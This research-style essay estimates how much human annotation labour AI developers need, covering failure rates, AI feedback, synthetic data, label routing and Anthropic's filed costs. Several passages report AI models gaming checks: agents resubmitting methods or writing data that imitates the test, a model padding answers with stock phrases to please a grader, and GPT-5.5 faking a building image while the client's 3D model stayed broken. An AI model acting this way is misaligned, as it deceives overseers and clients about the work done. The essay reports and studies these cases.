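By that standard f is close to 100 percent, but it would be wrong to use that number in the labour formula. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that work. If researchers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the failure rate on the remaining tasks will stay high however much work models automate. Finishing a report that already meets 65 percent of the criteria may also take a person much less time than writing one from scratch, so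 a failure does not necessarily mean a full day's human work.

The Remote Labor Index uses the same projects for every model, so it is better suited to measuring change. It consists of 240 real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result. Scale AI, which helped to develop the index, reported at its launch that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. These six projects were mostly cheaper ones, which had earned the original freelancers $1,720 in total, or about $290 each, compared with an average of $600 per project across the index.

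Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The evaluators could test it on only 218 of the projects, but it would still have scored 14.6 percent if it had failed all the others. Some failures were hard to spot. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model the client needed remained faulty.

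### Choosing which cases to label

Developers can also save labour by choosing more carefully which cases people label. In active learning, they train a model on a small set of labelled cases, run it on a large unlabelled pool, and ask people to label the cases whose labels would improve it most. They then retrain the model and repeat.

If a reward model gives two replies an equal chance of being preferred, a person's choice between them provides one bit of information. If the model already gives one reply an 88 percent chance, the choice provides only about half a bit on average. But the model may be uncertain because people disagree, and then paying for another opinion adds little. A good method for selecting pairs to label has to find those where the model lacks knowledge, and avoid choosing many versions of the same case.

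*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does both. The researchers simulated buying labels from two existing collections of human comparisons of summaries, and the method needed 33 to 68 percent fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance. In practice, a developer would also have to pay for the computing and for any time annotators spend waiting for the next batch.

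A reduction of this size delays the growth in labelling but does not stop it. If the number of labels required doubled every year, using 33 percent fewer would delay reaching any given number by about seven months, and using 68 percent fewer would delay it by about 20 months. Active learning also selects only from cases already in the pool, so it cannot pick out a contract clause that no customer has mentioned yet. It may also overlook cases where the model is confident but wrong.

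### How quickly would failures have to fall?

The number of failing kinds, N × f, shrinks only if f falls by a larger factor than N rises. In the earlier example with β at 0.6, a tenfold increase in use brings four times as many new kinds of case. A model that fails 20 percent of them would have to cut its failure rate to 5 percent to keep the number of failing kinds level. If new kinds grew almost ninefold, as they might when Zipf's exponent is 1, the rate would have to fall to about 2.2 percent.

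When a model starts from a low success rate, even rapid progress reduces failures only slightly. On the Remote Labor Index, the best success rate rose more than sixfold in eight months, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5 to 83.9 percent. A rise of about 16 percent in N over the same period would have offset that fall. An improvement from 90 to 95 percent success, however, halves the failures. Annotation work could therefore grow quickly while models are entering a field and shrink later, even if they improve steadily throughout.

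The breadth of each improvement matters as much as its size. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, distinguish abrupt gains on small sets of tasks from continuous gains across many. Broad, continuous gains would lower f even in fields where a developer had bought no examples. Narrow gains would leave f high in each new field the developer entered, where N would be growing fastest.

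Better access to information could lower f too, since some failures, like the one on the outage clause, may disappear once the model is given the right document. But if a firm's exceptions exist only in the memory of an employee who has handled refunds for ten years, the model will keep failing on them until that person writes them down.

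## How much of the annotation can models do themselves?

In the labour formula, a is the share of failures that developers fix without human annotation labour. It is easy to overestimate, because a model can produce nearly all the labels for a kind of case that still needs some human work. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds and each takes people 10 hours. If a model takes over the grading but an expert still spends an hour writing criteria for each kind, a is zero and h, the human hours per kind, falls to one. The saving is the same as if models had fixed 90 percent of the kinds alone and people still spent 10 hours on each of the rest.

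For a developer who keeps meeting new kinds of case, the amount of annotation left to people matters less than whether they must repeat it for each kind or can do it once for many.

### AI feedback against written principles

AI feedback is a preference label or grade that a model produces in place of a person. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it at Anthropic to make an assistant less harmful. They wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give. Training then had two stages:

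1. A model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticises its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, several times over. The researchers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices help to train a reward model, and the rest works as in RLHF.

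Nobody labelled harmful answers for this training, yet crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. Models made 182,831 comparisons about harm, but people made the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, more than 40 percent of the total. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and made over 18,000 further comparisons to test the finished models.

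People can write the principles once, because a rule about harm applies to many kinds of cases. But such a general rule would not determine how the refund model should handle an outage clause.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI feedback under equal conditions, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained the same model on preference labels from either people or a larger model. Human judges liked the two versions equally for summaries and almost equally for helpful conversation. They rated 88 percent of replies harmless from the version trained on AI labels, and 76 percent from the version trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

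The labelling model tended to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed it every pair in both orders. They also checked how often its choices matched human ones, but for summaries they used only pairs where people had felt confident in their choice. The study is therefore good evidence about ordinary requests but offers little evidence about ambiguous ones.

### Synthetic examples

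Models can also write the training examples. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) showed a model three sample tasks and asked it to invent a fourth. They used five sets of samples, 15 tasks in all, which they estimated would take a person about an hour to write. A program removed duplicates and badly formed tasks, and the model wrote the answers. The model also rephrased the instructions, which brought the collection to 240,670 examples.

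The researchers checked 200 examples and found 113 correct. Of the rest, 43 had wrong answers, 35 had material that did not fit the task, and nine had instructions that made no sense. A model trained on this collection still did about as well as models trained on examples that people had compiled, and better on some tests.

That many mistakes may be tolerable when the aim is to teach a model to follow instructions in general. They would do much more harm in refund training, where a fifth of the examples would teach the model to pay the wrong people. Someone who understands the contracts would have to check the answers, or find another way to make sure they are correct.

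### Verifiable rewards and rubrics

A verifiable reward can provide that guarantee. A programmer could write a generator that picks a refund period, a number of outage days and a request date, then writes a contract to match. The generator can compute the right answer from the facts it picked, so it can produce a million contracts and check the payment ledger after each attempt by the model. If the generator takes 20 hours to write and test and covers 50 kinds of clause, people spend an average of 24 minutes on each kind. They still have to decide which clauses matter and make sure the model cannot cheat.

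However, a program has nothing to calculate when a clause promises a refund after "unreasonable" disruption. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that, for work like this, developers have extended AI feedback from preference labels to rewards based on rubrics, which a model uses to grade answers. A model can also draft the rubric from the contract and a good sample answer, and an expert can then correct it. This is probably quicker than writing a rubric from scratch, but the expert has to notice what the draft leaves out.

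The wording of the criteria can greatly change the labels a model assigns. In the study of TikTok comments about immigrants, Hakimi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label about 26,000 comments. It labelled 30 percent hostile when given a single overall question, but 22 percent when given the two simpler questions that the team had written for its human workers. Among comments about welfare and economic competition, the share fell from 62 to 34 percent.

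The developer may also have to repeat some of this work whenever it replaces the grading model. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes revising a set of labelling instructions with the help of Meta's Llama and then giving them to Google's Gemma. Gemma's labels changed in roughly the same direction but did not improve as much on new texts.

### What does a fixed budget buy?

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and machine labels at equal cost, because comparing equal numbers hides the main advantage of machine labels, their low price. They assumed $1.30 for a human example (a pair of answers with a preference), and calculated about 1 cent for a machine-made example of helpful conversation and 2 cents for one of summarising. For $1,000, a developer can buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 machine-made examples of conversation.

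They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one source or the other. A judging model compared each trained model's answers with reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

Machine-made data did better than human-made data at every budget where the researchers tried both. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, and then it levelled off. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88 to 79 percent when spending rose to $1,000. All the examples came from one small model and one judge, so additional examples probably added less and less that was new.

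Models trained on human data improved more slowly but kept improving. At $13,000, the best human source beat the best machine-made result on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summarising, human data never matched machine-made data. The first human examples harmed one model, whose win rate on summaries fell from 41 to 20 percent after $300 of training data and took about $7,800 to recover.

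With a budget of $13,000, of which 95 to 99 percent was spent on human data, combining the sources generally gave worse results than using the better one alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from adding AI feedback to human feedback.

The quality of human data varied greatly. The successful source was HelpSteer3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that three to five people judged each example, and that those judging science questions had relevant degrees and those judging code had software experience. Another source inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and every model trained on it became less helpful than it was before training.

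The assumed price of $1.30 comes from an older project with crowdworkers and is probably too low for several qualified people per example. At a realistic price, human data would take even longer to catch up. However, a model picked the winner of each comparison. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task. Both tasks were also common, so the results are better evidence about ordinary skills than about edge cases.

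### Human and machine labels for hostile comments

Hakimi and colleagues compared human labels with GPT-5.2's on a harder judgement, whether a comment is hostile to immigrants. They used each set of labels to train small classifiers to make this judgement, then tested the classifiers on comments that several people had labelled. The table gives results for one of the four classifiers. The F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most comments of a given type and seldom mislabels others as that type. A perfect classifier scores 1. The scores shown are averages over hostile and other comments.

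| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2, same number | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2, whole collection | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |

Two other classifiers also did better when trained on GPT-5.2's full set of labels than on human ones, while the fourth did slightly worse. The human labels were a fairly weak baseline, since each was a single crowdworker's quick judgement.

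The classifiers wrongly flagged about two harmless comments for every hostile one they missed, whether the labels came from people or from GPT-5.2. With labels from Qwen3.5, an openly available model, they wrongly flagged about three.

The classifiers trained on machine labels were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. With GPT-5.2's labels, they were over 90 percent confident in 11 to 30 percent of their errors, and with Qwen3.5's labels, in 21 to 39 percent. With human labels, the figure was 2 to 14 percent.

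GPT-5.2 could supply every training label, but people still had to label the test set, so the model could have replaced only 47 percent of the judgements the team bought. If a developer needs a new human-labelled test set for each new kind of case, the work of labelling test sets will keep growing with N.

### Automated researchers

Models can now help decide what training data to make. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to correct in small models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared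 their results and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that damaged the small model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

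For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, while the ideas from six researchers closed 20 percent. The human average makes the agents' lead look larger than it was, since Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human one.

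Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers each had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, and some of that many will score well by luck. The study does show that trying many ideas has become cheap. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours, excluding training. A human researcher, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, cost up to $1,200 for one untested idea.

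In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, about 2,400 examples had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full training closed 72 percent in the released model. Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, but that data had to cover much more than the ten failures measured in the trial.

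The agents improved on all ten failures, but this does not show that a is close to 1. Some gaps stayed mostly open, and the researchers had chosen well-studied failures that already had public tests. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests and agents search for methods. A new or rare failure may have no test for the agents to improve against. A person would have to notice the outage clause and build a test for it before agents could start work.

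### Shared errors, ambiguous cases and weak graders

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models each miss 10 percent of errors, 1 percent get past both when the misses are independent, and 10 percent when both miss the same errors. Hakimi and colleagues found a shared mistake in GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, which come from different companies. Both models labelled comments about border control hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points depending on the setup.

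*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more broadly that much of safety research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. It concludes that automated work could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving a developer confident in an unsafe model. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and unnoticed errors are hard to count.

Agreement between people and models also depends on the subject, and in the TikTok study it ranged from 37 to 96 percent across topics. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports that models labelling Bengali social media posts missed on average 80 percent of 46 hateful posts and 75 percent of 35 sarcastic ones, usually choosing a default such as "no" or "neutral". They also missed 57 percent of 84 posts on specialised subjects such as technology and the economy. These are small samples in one language, but the errors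 were concentrated in the kinds of posts on which a developer would most want a person's opinion.

A disagreement does not prove that the model is wrong, because people often disagree with each other too. Pairs of human workers in the TikTok study agreed 56 to 69 percent of the time on disputed topics and over 90 percent on clear ones. Contradictory labels can also do harm. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting.

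Models can exploit automated graders as well. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In the study of automated researchers, a monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, which could score higher by chance, and in ten it wrote training data that imitated the test. More cheating may have gone unnoticed, and repairing a grader that models have learned to exploit takes skilled human work.

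### How often are machine labels wrong on rare cases?

A model can have a high average score and still do badly on rare cases. In one collection that *When F1 Is Not Enough* examines, the category with the worst labels contains only 6.5 percent of the texts, so it has little effect on the overall score. A model that labelled half of that category and 98 percent of everything else correctly would still be right nearly 95 percent of the time.

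Errors can even cancel out, so checking only the total can miss them. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model called Zephyr labelled 43 percent of a set of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the right proportion. But it missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the others.

When a model is looking for something very rare, even a tiny error rate can make most of its positive labels wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates what happens when one post in 1,000 breaks a rule. In a million posts, a model that finds 90 percent of the violations will correctly flag 900. If it also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless posts, it will wrongly flag 999, so more than half of the flagged posts will be harmless even though the model labelled 99.9 percent of all posts correctly.

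*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) reports that most models given bank transactions without training for the task flagged nearly three times as many as were illicit. In medical diagnosis, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that language models ranked the right disease first in about 40 percent of cases involving less rare diseases, but almost never for the rarest. A program that looks up diseases by their symptoms did almost equally well on both groups, so the best substitute for a person may not be a language model.

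### Sending the uncertain cases to people

In routing, a model labels every case and scores the risk that each label is wrong. People review the riskiest cases, and the developer accepts the machine labels for the rest. This differs from active learning, which selects the cases a model would learn most from.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tests the idea on 46,479 machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of the 500 translations with the highest risk scores, 28 percent had major errors, compared with 1.4 to 4.6 percent in the lower-risk groups. A reviewer who read those 500 would find nearly ten times as many major errors per hour as one who read a random selection.

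That reviewer would still miss most of the errors. The 500 translations contain about 140 major errors out of an estimated 1,363 in the whole collection, so reading 1 percent of the text would catch about 10 percent of them. A panel of language models decided what counted as an error, so these figures exclude any errors the whole panel missed.

Routing depends on a risk score that rises when the label is wrong. Overconfidence like that reported by Hakimi and colleagues makes routing less effective, because fewer mistakes look uncertain enough to reach a person. *AMLworld-Compact* describes a similar difficulty in choosing between a trained fraud detector and a language model. The detector's average score was 0.13 on transactions that only the language model classified correctly and 0.08 on those that only the detector did. Both averages were so far below the detector's alarm threshold of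 0.80 that the score alone would be a poor guide for choosing between them.

A developer could instead choose the mixture of human and machine annotation likely to train the best model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method that Miranda and colleagues published in 2025. HyPER predicts how well a reward model would perform under different ways of assigning comparisons to people or machines, then picks the one with the best predicted performance. It was tested on reward models and on choosing the best of several answers, but not on training the language model itself.

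### Does automation shrink human work or move it?

Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm, argues in an undated blog post that annotation is moving to people who are harder to find. Models already do simple tasks well, it says, so further training needs experts who can tell a good answer from a slightly better one. It expects human data to remain critical for at least another decade, especially in fields such as law and medicine where no program can check the answer. The firm has an interest in this forecast because it invites founders of data companies to contact it.

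Part of its argument is that a model cannot judge what it does not know, and can only produce synthetic data from patterns it has already learned. The results from the automated researchers weaken this claim, at least for behaviour. Nearly three quarters of their methods used answers written by the model they were correcting, and succeeded without a stronger model to imitate. The automated researchers also did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. But tests already existed for the failures they corrected, and a private refund policy would be new information that a model could not learn through practice.

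The history of driverless cars supports both sides. Amplify Partners recounts that labelling companies grew by marking pedestrians and lorries in pictures, and that this growth stalled in the early 2020s as the technology matured and cars collected more data on the road. The companies then found new customers in language-model developers, who wanted harder work from better-qualified people.

Spending on annotation can also rise while the hours people work fall. Suppose general raters earn $12 an hour, models take over 90 percent of their hours, and the remaining 10 percent now need specialists at $150 an hour. People work a tenth as many hours, but total pay rises by 25 percent. At these rates, the developer saves on pay only if models take over more than 92 percent of the hours.

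## Is annotation labour a limit on model development?

A developer could run out of money for annotation, or have the money but fail to get enough good work done in time. Accounts that Anthropic published in late 2026 suggest that a shortage of money is unlikely for now, because the company spends far more on computing than it was reportedly considering spending on RL environments. A shortage of good work is harder to rule out, because higher pay does little to increase the supply of some kinds of expertise or to shorten some delays.

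### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the prospectus for its planned public sale of shares. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results. The largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that Anthropic uses to train models and run them for customers.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of total operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which is based on an early copy of the filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure spending at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million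 for the same six months, so Anthropic's total costs were $16.98 billion.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Total operating costs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $12.65 billion | $5.3 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.98 billion | $8.0 billion |
| July to September 2026 | About $9.8 billion | $17.52 billion | About $7.7 billion |

The compute figure in the last row comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which reports that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over the first nine months of the year. This implies an increase from about $4.4 billion to about $18.8 billion, and subtracting the first-half expenses leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

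Tom's Hardware names three main costs in the prospectus: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. It mentions no separate line for data or contractors. Anthropic's annotation spending is therefore probably included in the last column, which gives an upper bound on that spending.

The bound is very loose. Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that marketing and fees to partners who resell Claude were about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or $3.1 billion. That leaves about $4.9 billion for everything from salaries to data. The third quarter's $7.7 billion includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, which is unrelated to training models.

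The costs in the last column have also grown faster than compute. Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so its costs other than compute were about $0.9 billion. A year later they were about nine times as high, while compute was about four times as high. Annotation may have contributed to the $7.1 billion increase, but partner fees and marketing account for about $3 billion of it.

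### How large is the bill for human data?

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The report, which Barber and Denain cite, does not establish how much Anthropic went on to spend. The figure also covers only environments, and Anthropic may also have spent money on comparisons, rubrics and its own task builders.

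Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $21.7 billion between October 2025 and September 2026. A $1 billion budget would have been less than 5 percent of that. The proportion would have looked larger when the discussion took place, since $1 billion is 14 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

Some of this compute serves customers instead of helping to develop new models. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the first-half total went on training, research and internal use, or about $11.9 billion a year. $1 billion is about 8 percent of that. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. They expected both companies to spend far more on compute than on RL environments.

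The data companies' revenues offer a rough check. Mercor, Handshake, Surge and Micro1 together take in about $5.5 billion a year, by the latest estimates. Anthropic alone spent $9.8 billion on compute in three months. Even if Anthropic had been the only customer of all four companies, it would have paid them only about 14 percent of what it spends on compute at that rate. The total leaves out smaller sellers and the people whom developers employ directly, but these would have to be several times larger than the four companies combined to bring the total close to Anthropic's compute costs.

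Human data does not seem to be a rapidly growing share of spending either. Mercor's annual revenue rate roughly tripled during 2026, while Anthropic's compute costs in the first nine months were 4.3 times as high as a year earlier. One seller and one buyer are not enough to establish a trend, but if annotation were about to become unaffordable, sales of human data would probably be growing faster than spending on compute.

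Anthropic could also pay much more than it was discussing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, cites company holdings of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A billion dollars is less than 1 percent of that total.

However, most of this money may be needed elsewhere. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its agreements with Google and Amazon require minimum payments even if it does not use the capacity. By contrast, data companies have ended contractors' projects with an email. If Anthropic ran short of money, annotation would be one of the easier costs to cut, even if cutting it made the compute less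 useful.

### Why cheap tasks can waste compute

Mechanize, the company behind the estimate of $2,400 in compute per task, argues that saving on human work is usually a mistake. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from a choice that every developer faces. It can pay engineers to craft a small number of tasks by hand, or have software generate many tasks that are less varied and give the model a weaker signal. They estimate how much compute each task uses:

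1. The model produces about 500,000 tokens in one attempt at a task. Typical attempts ran to about 100,000 when they were writing, but lengths were growing fivefold a year.
2. A million tokens are worth $15, the price that xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. One attempt therefore costs $7.50.
3. The model makes 64 attempts at each task, so that training can reinforce the better ones. This costs $480.
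4. The developer uses the task in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

The arithmetic is correct. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the same calculation gives $480 over five runs, close to the roughly $500 they considered the minimum a developer should have been spending per task in August 2025.

They then argue that tasks and compute are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is enough of the other. Suppose one task costs $100 and a better one costs $1,000. With $2,400 of compute added to each, the totals are $2,500 and $3,400, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36 percent more from it. If compute cost nothing, the model would have to learn ten times as much from the better task to justify its price.

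The $15 figure is open to question because it is the price customers pay, not the cost of producing the tokens. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If the same margin applied to the tokens in Mechanize's example, the compute for a task would cost about $350. The model would then have to learn three times as much from the $1,000 task to justify its price.

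Erdil and colleagues answer that a developer who trains on those tokens gives up the chance to sell them. This holds only if customers would have bought them. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so the selling price is probably a reasonable measure of what Anthropic gives up, though it would be a poor one for a developer with idle chips.

A developer cannot work out how much of each input to buy just from knowing that they are complements. Flour and yeast are complements in bread, but a baker spends far more on flour. Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize assume that spending per task will rise in proportion to compute, and predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported $200 to $2,000 per task, so prices had not reached the predicted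 level by then. Mechanize has a financial interest in the prediction because it sells the expensive kind of task.

If the prediction is right, it partly supports and partly weakens the claim about annotation. Developers would need more skilled labour for every task, and Erdil and colleagues expect them to replace many low-paid contractors with full-time experts who spend months learning the context. But if spending on tasks only keeps pace with spending on compute, annotation remains a steady share of the budget, and a developer that can afford the compute can also afford the tasks.

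### Paying for all the training text

Developers would spend far more on human labour if they had to pay for the text they use in pre-training. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The estimate assumes that everyone types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. A thousand words would then cost about $2.14, and a trillion words about $2.1 billion.

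Even at these rates, the text costs at least ten times as much as training the model in every case studied, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. The true value of the work is probably much higher. The method gives a value of $85,560 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but the 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

This is a hypothetical replacement cost, which Kandpal and Raffel use to argue that developers owe writers compensation. Developers collected most of the text from the internet and paid little or nothing for it. Its writers had their own reasons for writing it, and nobody has to write it again for the next model. An annotation bill, by contrast, consists of wages that a developer actually pays, and the developer has to pay more when it needs work on new cases.

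The estimate still helps to explain why annotation bills have been so small compared with the amount of human work that models depend on. Developers got an enormous amount of human writing for pre-training at almost no cost, and they pay people mainly for what that writing lacks. If courts or legislators made them pay for the pre-training text too, the cost of human work could well limit development, though not because of edge cases.

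### Putting numbers into the labour formula

Published budgets show what developers can pay but not how much work a growing number of edge cases would require. The labour formula can give a rough idea, though every value in the table below is invented. The numbers of new kinds of edge case come from the earlier example with β at 0.6: 2.5 million in a product's first billion uses, and 7.5 million more by ten billion. The table assumes that an hour of work costs $100, including any agency's margin, and that a full-time worker provides 2,000 hours a year.

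| Scenario | New kinds (N) | Failed (f) | Fixed without people (a) | Hours each (h) | Annual cost | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2.5 million | 5% | 80% | 6 | $15 million | 75 |
| Second year, harder cases | 7.5 million | 5% | 80% | 24 | $180 million | 900 |
| Second year, better model | 7.5 million | 2.5% | 80% | 24 | $90 million | 450 |
| Second year, much worse model | 7.5 million | 50% | 50% | 24 | $4.5 billion | 22,500 |

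In the first year, the model fails on 125,000 kinds of case. Developers fix 100,000 of these without human annotation, and the other 25,000 take six hours of human work each. The second year requires 12 times as much labour because three times as many kinds of case appear and each takes four times as long. The labour required falls by half if the failure rate does.

A bill of $180 million is less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the year to September 2026. A bill of $4.5 billion is about a fifth of that spending. It would be a serious expense, and the work would need nearly three times as much labour as Mercor's contractors would supply at an average of $45 an hour. The bill would be as large as the compute costs only if the model failed nearly every new kind of case and developers could fix almost none of them without people. The second year would then cost $18 billion.

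These results depend on what counts as a kind of case. If Zipf's exponent were 1, as in an earlier example, about 56 million kinds would appear in the first year, and the bill would be about $340 million instead of $15 million. The assumed hours are also too low for cases that need several training tasks. Six hours at $100 is $600, which might buy one RL task. If each of the 75,000 kinds that reach people in the second year needed ten tasks at $1,000 each, the bill would be $750 million.

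Whether the bill eventually becomes a limit depends more on how fast it grows than on its size in one year. When total use grows by a factor g, the number of kinds grows by g^β, so the hours per case can grow by

g^(1 − β)

before human work per use starts to rise, if f and a stay the same. With β at 0.6 and a tenfold increase in use, this is 10^0.4, the factor of about 2.5 from the earlier example. If β were close enough to 1 for the number of kinds to grow ninefold, the hours per case could rise only about 11 percent.

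The table covers the start of a product's life, when the margin is slightly wider. The second year has nine billion uses and three times as many new kinds as the first, so the hours could have tripled to 18. They went up to 24 instead, and the cost of annotation rose from 1.5 to 2 cents per use. With the better model, that cost fell to 1 cent.

If this continued, with total use rising tenfold and hours per case quadrupling every year while f and a stayed the same, the bill would be about $2.9 billion in the third year and $46 billion in the fourth. Growth like this would support the claim, but it would require 384 hours, or nearly ten full-time weeks, of work on each kind of case in the fourth year. It would also mean that the model had become no less likely to fail, despite all the training. If f halved every year, the cost per use would fall.

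### Which cases would a developer pay to fix?

The formula assumes that developers pay to fix every failure that needs a person, but a sensible developer would leave many of them unfixed. Suppose a fix costs $600 and saves an employee who earns $40 an hour 15 minutes, or $10, each time the case comes up. The fix pays for itself only if the case comes up at least 60 times. If the fix costs $2,400, the case has to come up at least 240 times.

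Most kinds of case in the long tail never come up often enough to repay the cost of fixing them. If β is 0.6 and frequencies follow the pattern behind Heaps' law, about 60 percent of the kinds seen so far in a product's use have come up once, and only about 4 percent have come up 60 times or more. A developer that counted only its own savings would therefore pay to fix a small minority of the failures, unless one fix also covered many related kinds. Its bill would be much smaller than the one in the table.

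Somebody would still have to deal with the remaining failures. In the refund example, the model's developer might never pay anyone to work on the outage clause. The firm using the model would then have to keep an employee to check unusual contracts, or accept some wrong refusals. The cost of annotation can therefore limit a model's reliability on rare cases even when the developer spends little on annotation.

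A mistake that happens once a year may justify a great deal of work to fix if it involves a dangerous drug combination or a payment of $10 million. These cases tend to need the most qualified people, so a developer is most likely to run short of experts for them.

### Experts, supervisors and calendar time

In narrow specialities, a shortage of qualified people may limit developers long before a shortage of money does. If only 200 people understood some branch of tax law well enough to build tasks, and each could spare ten hours a week, they could supply 100,000 hours over 50 weeks. That would cover about 4,200 kinds of case at 24 hours each, and at $150 an hour it would cost $15 million. A laboratory could afford many times that amount, but it could get more hours only by persuading these people to leave their jobs or by training others.

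A general shortage of annotators would normally push up pay for the same work. The accounts of Mercor's contractors suggest the opposite, at least for writers and other generalists, who described falling rates and too few tasks to go round. Their experience is weak evidence about doctors or tax lawyers, whose pay could still be rising.

There is better evidence of a shortage of supervision. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to provide than expertise. One founder thought the main attraction of large data companies was that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a laboratory could by hiring people itself. Laboratories evidently pay extra for speed, which suggests that recruiting takes long enough to hold up their work.

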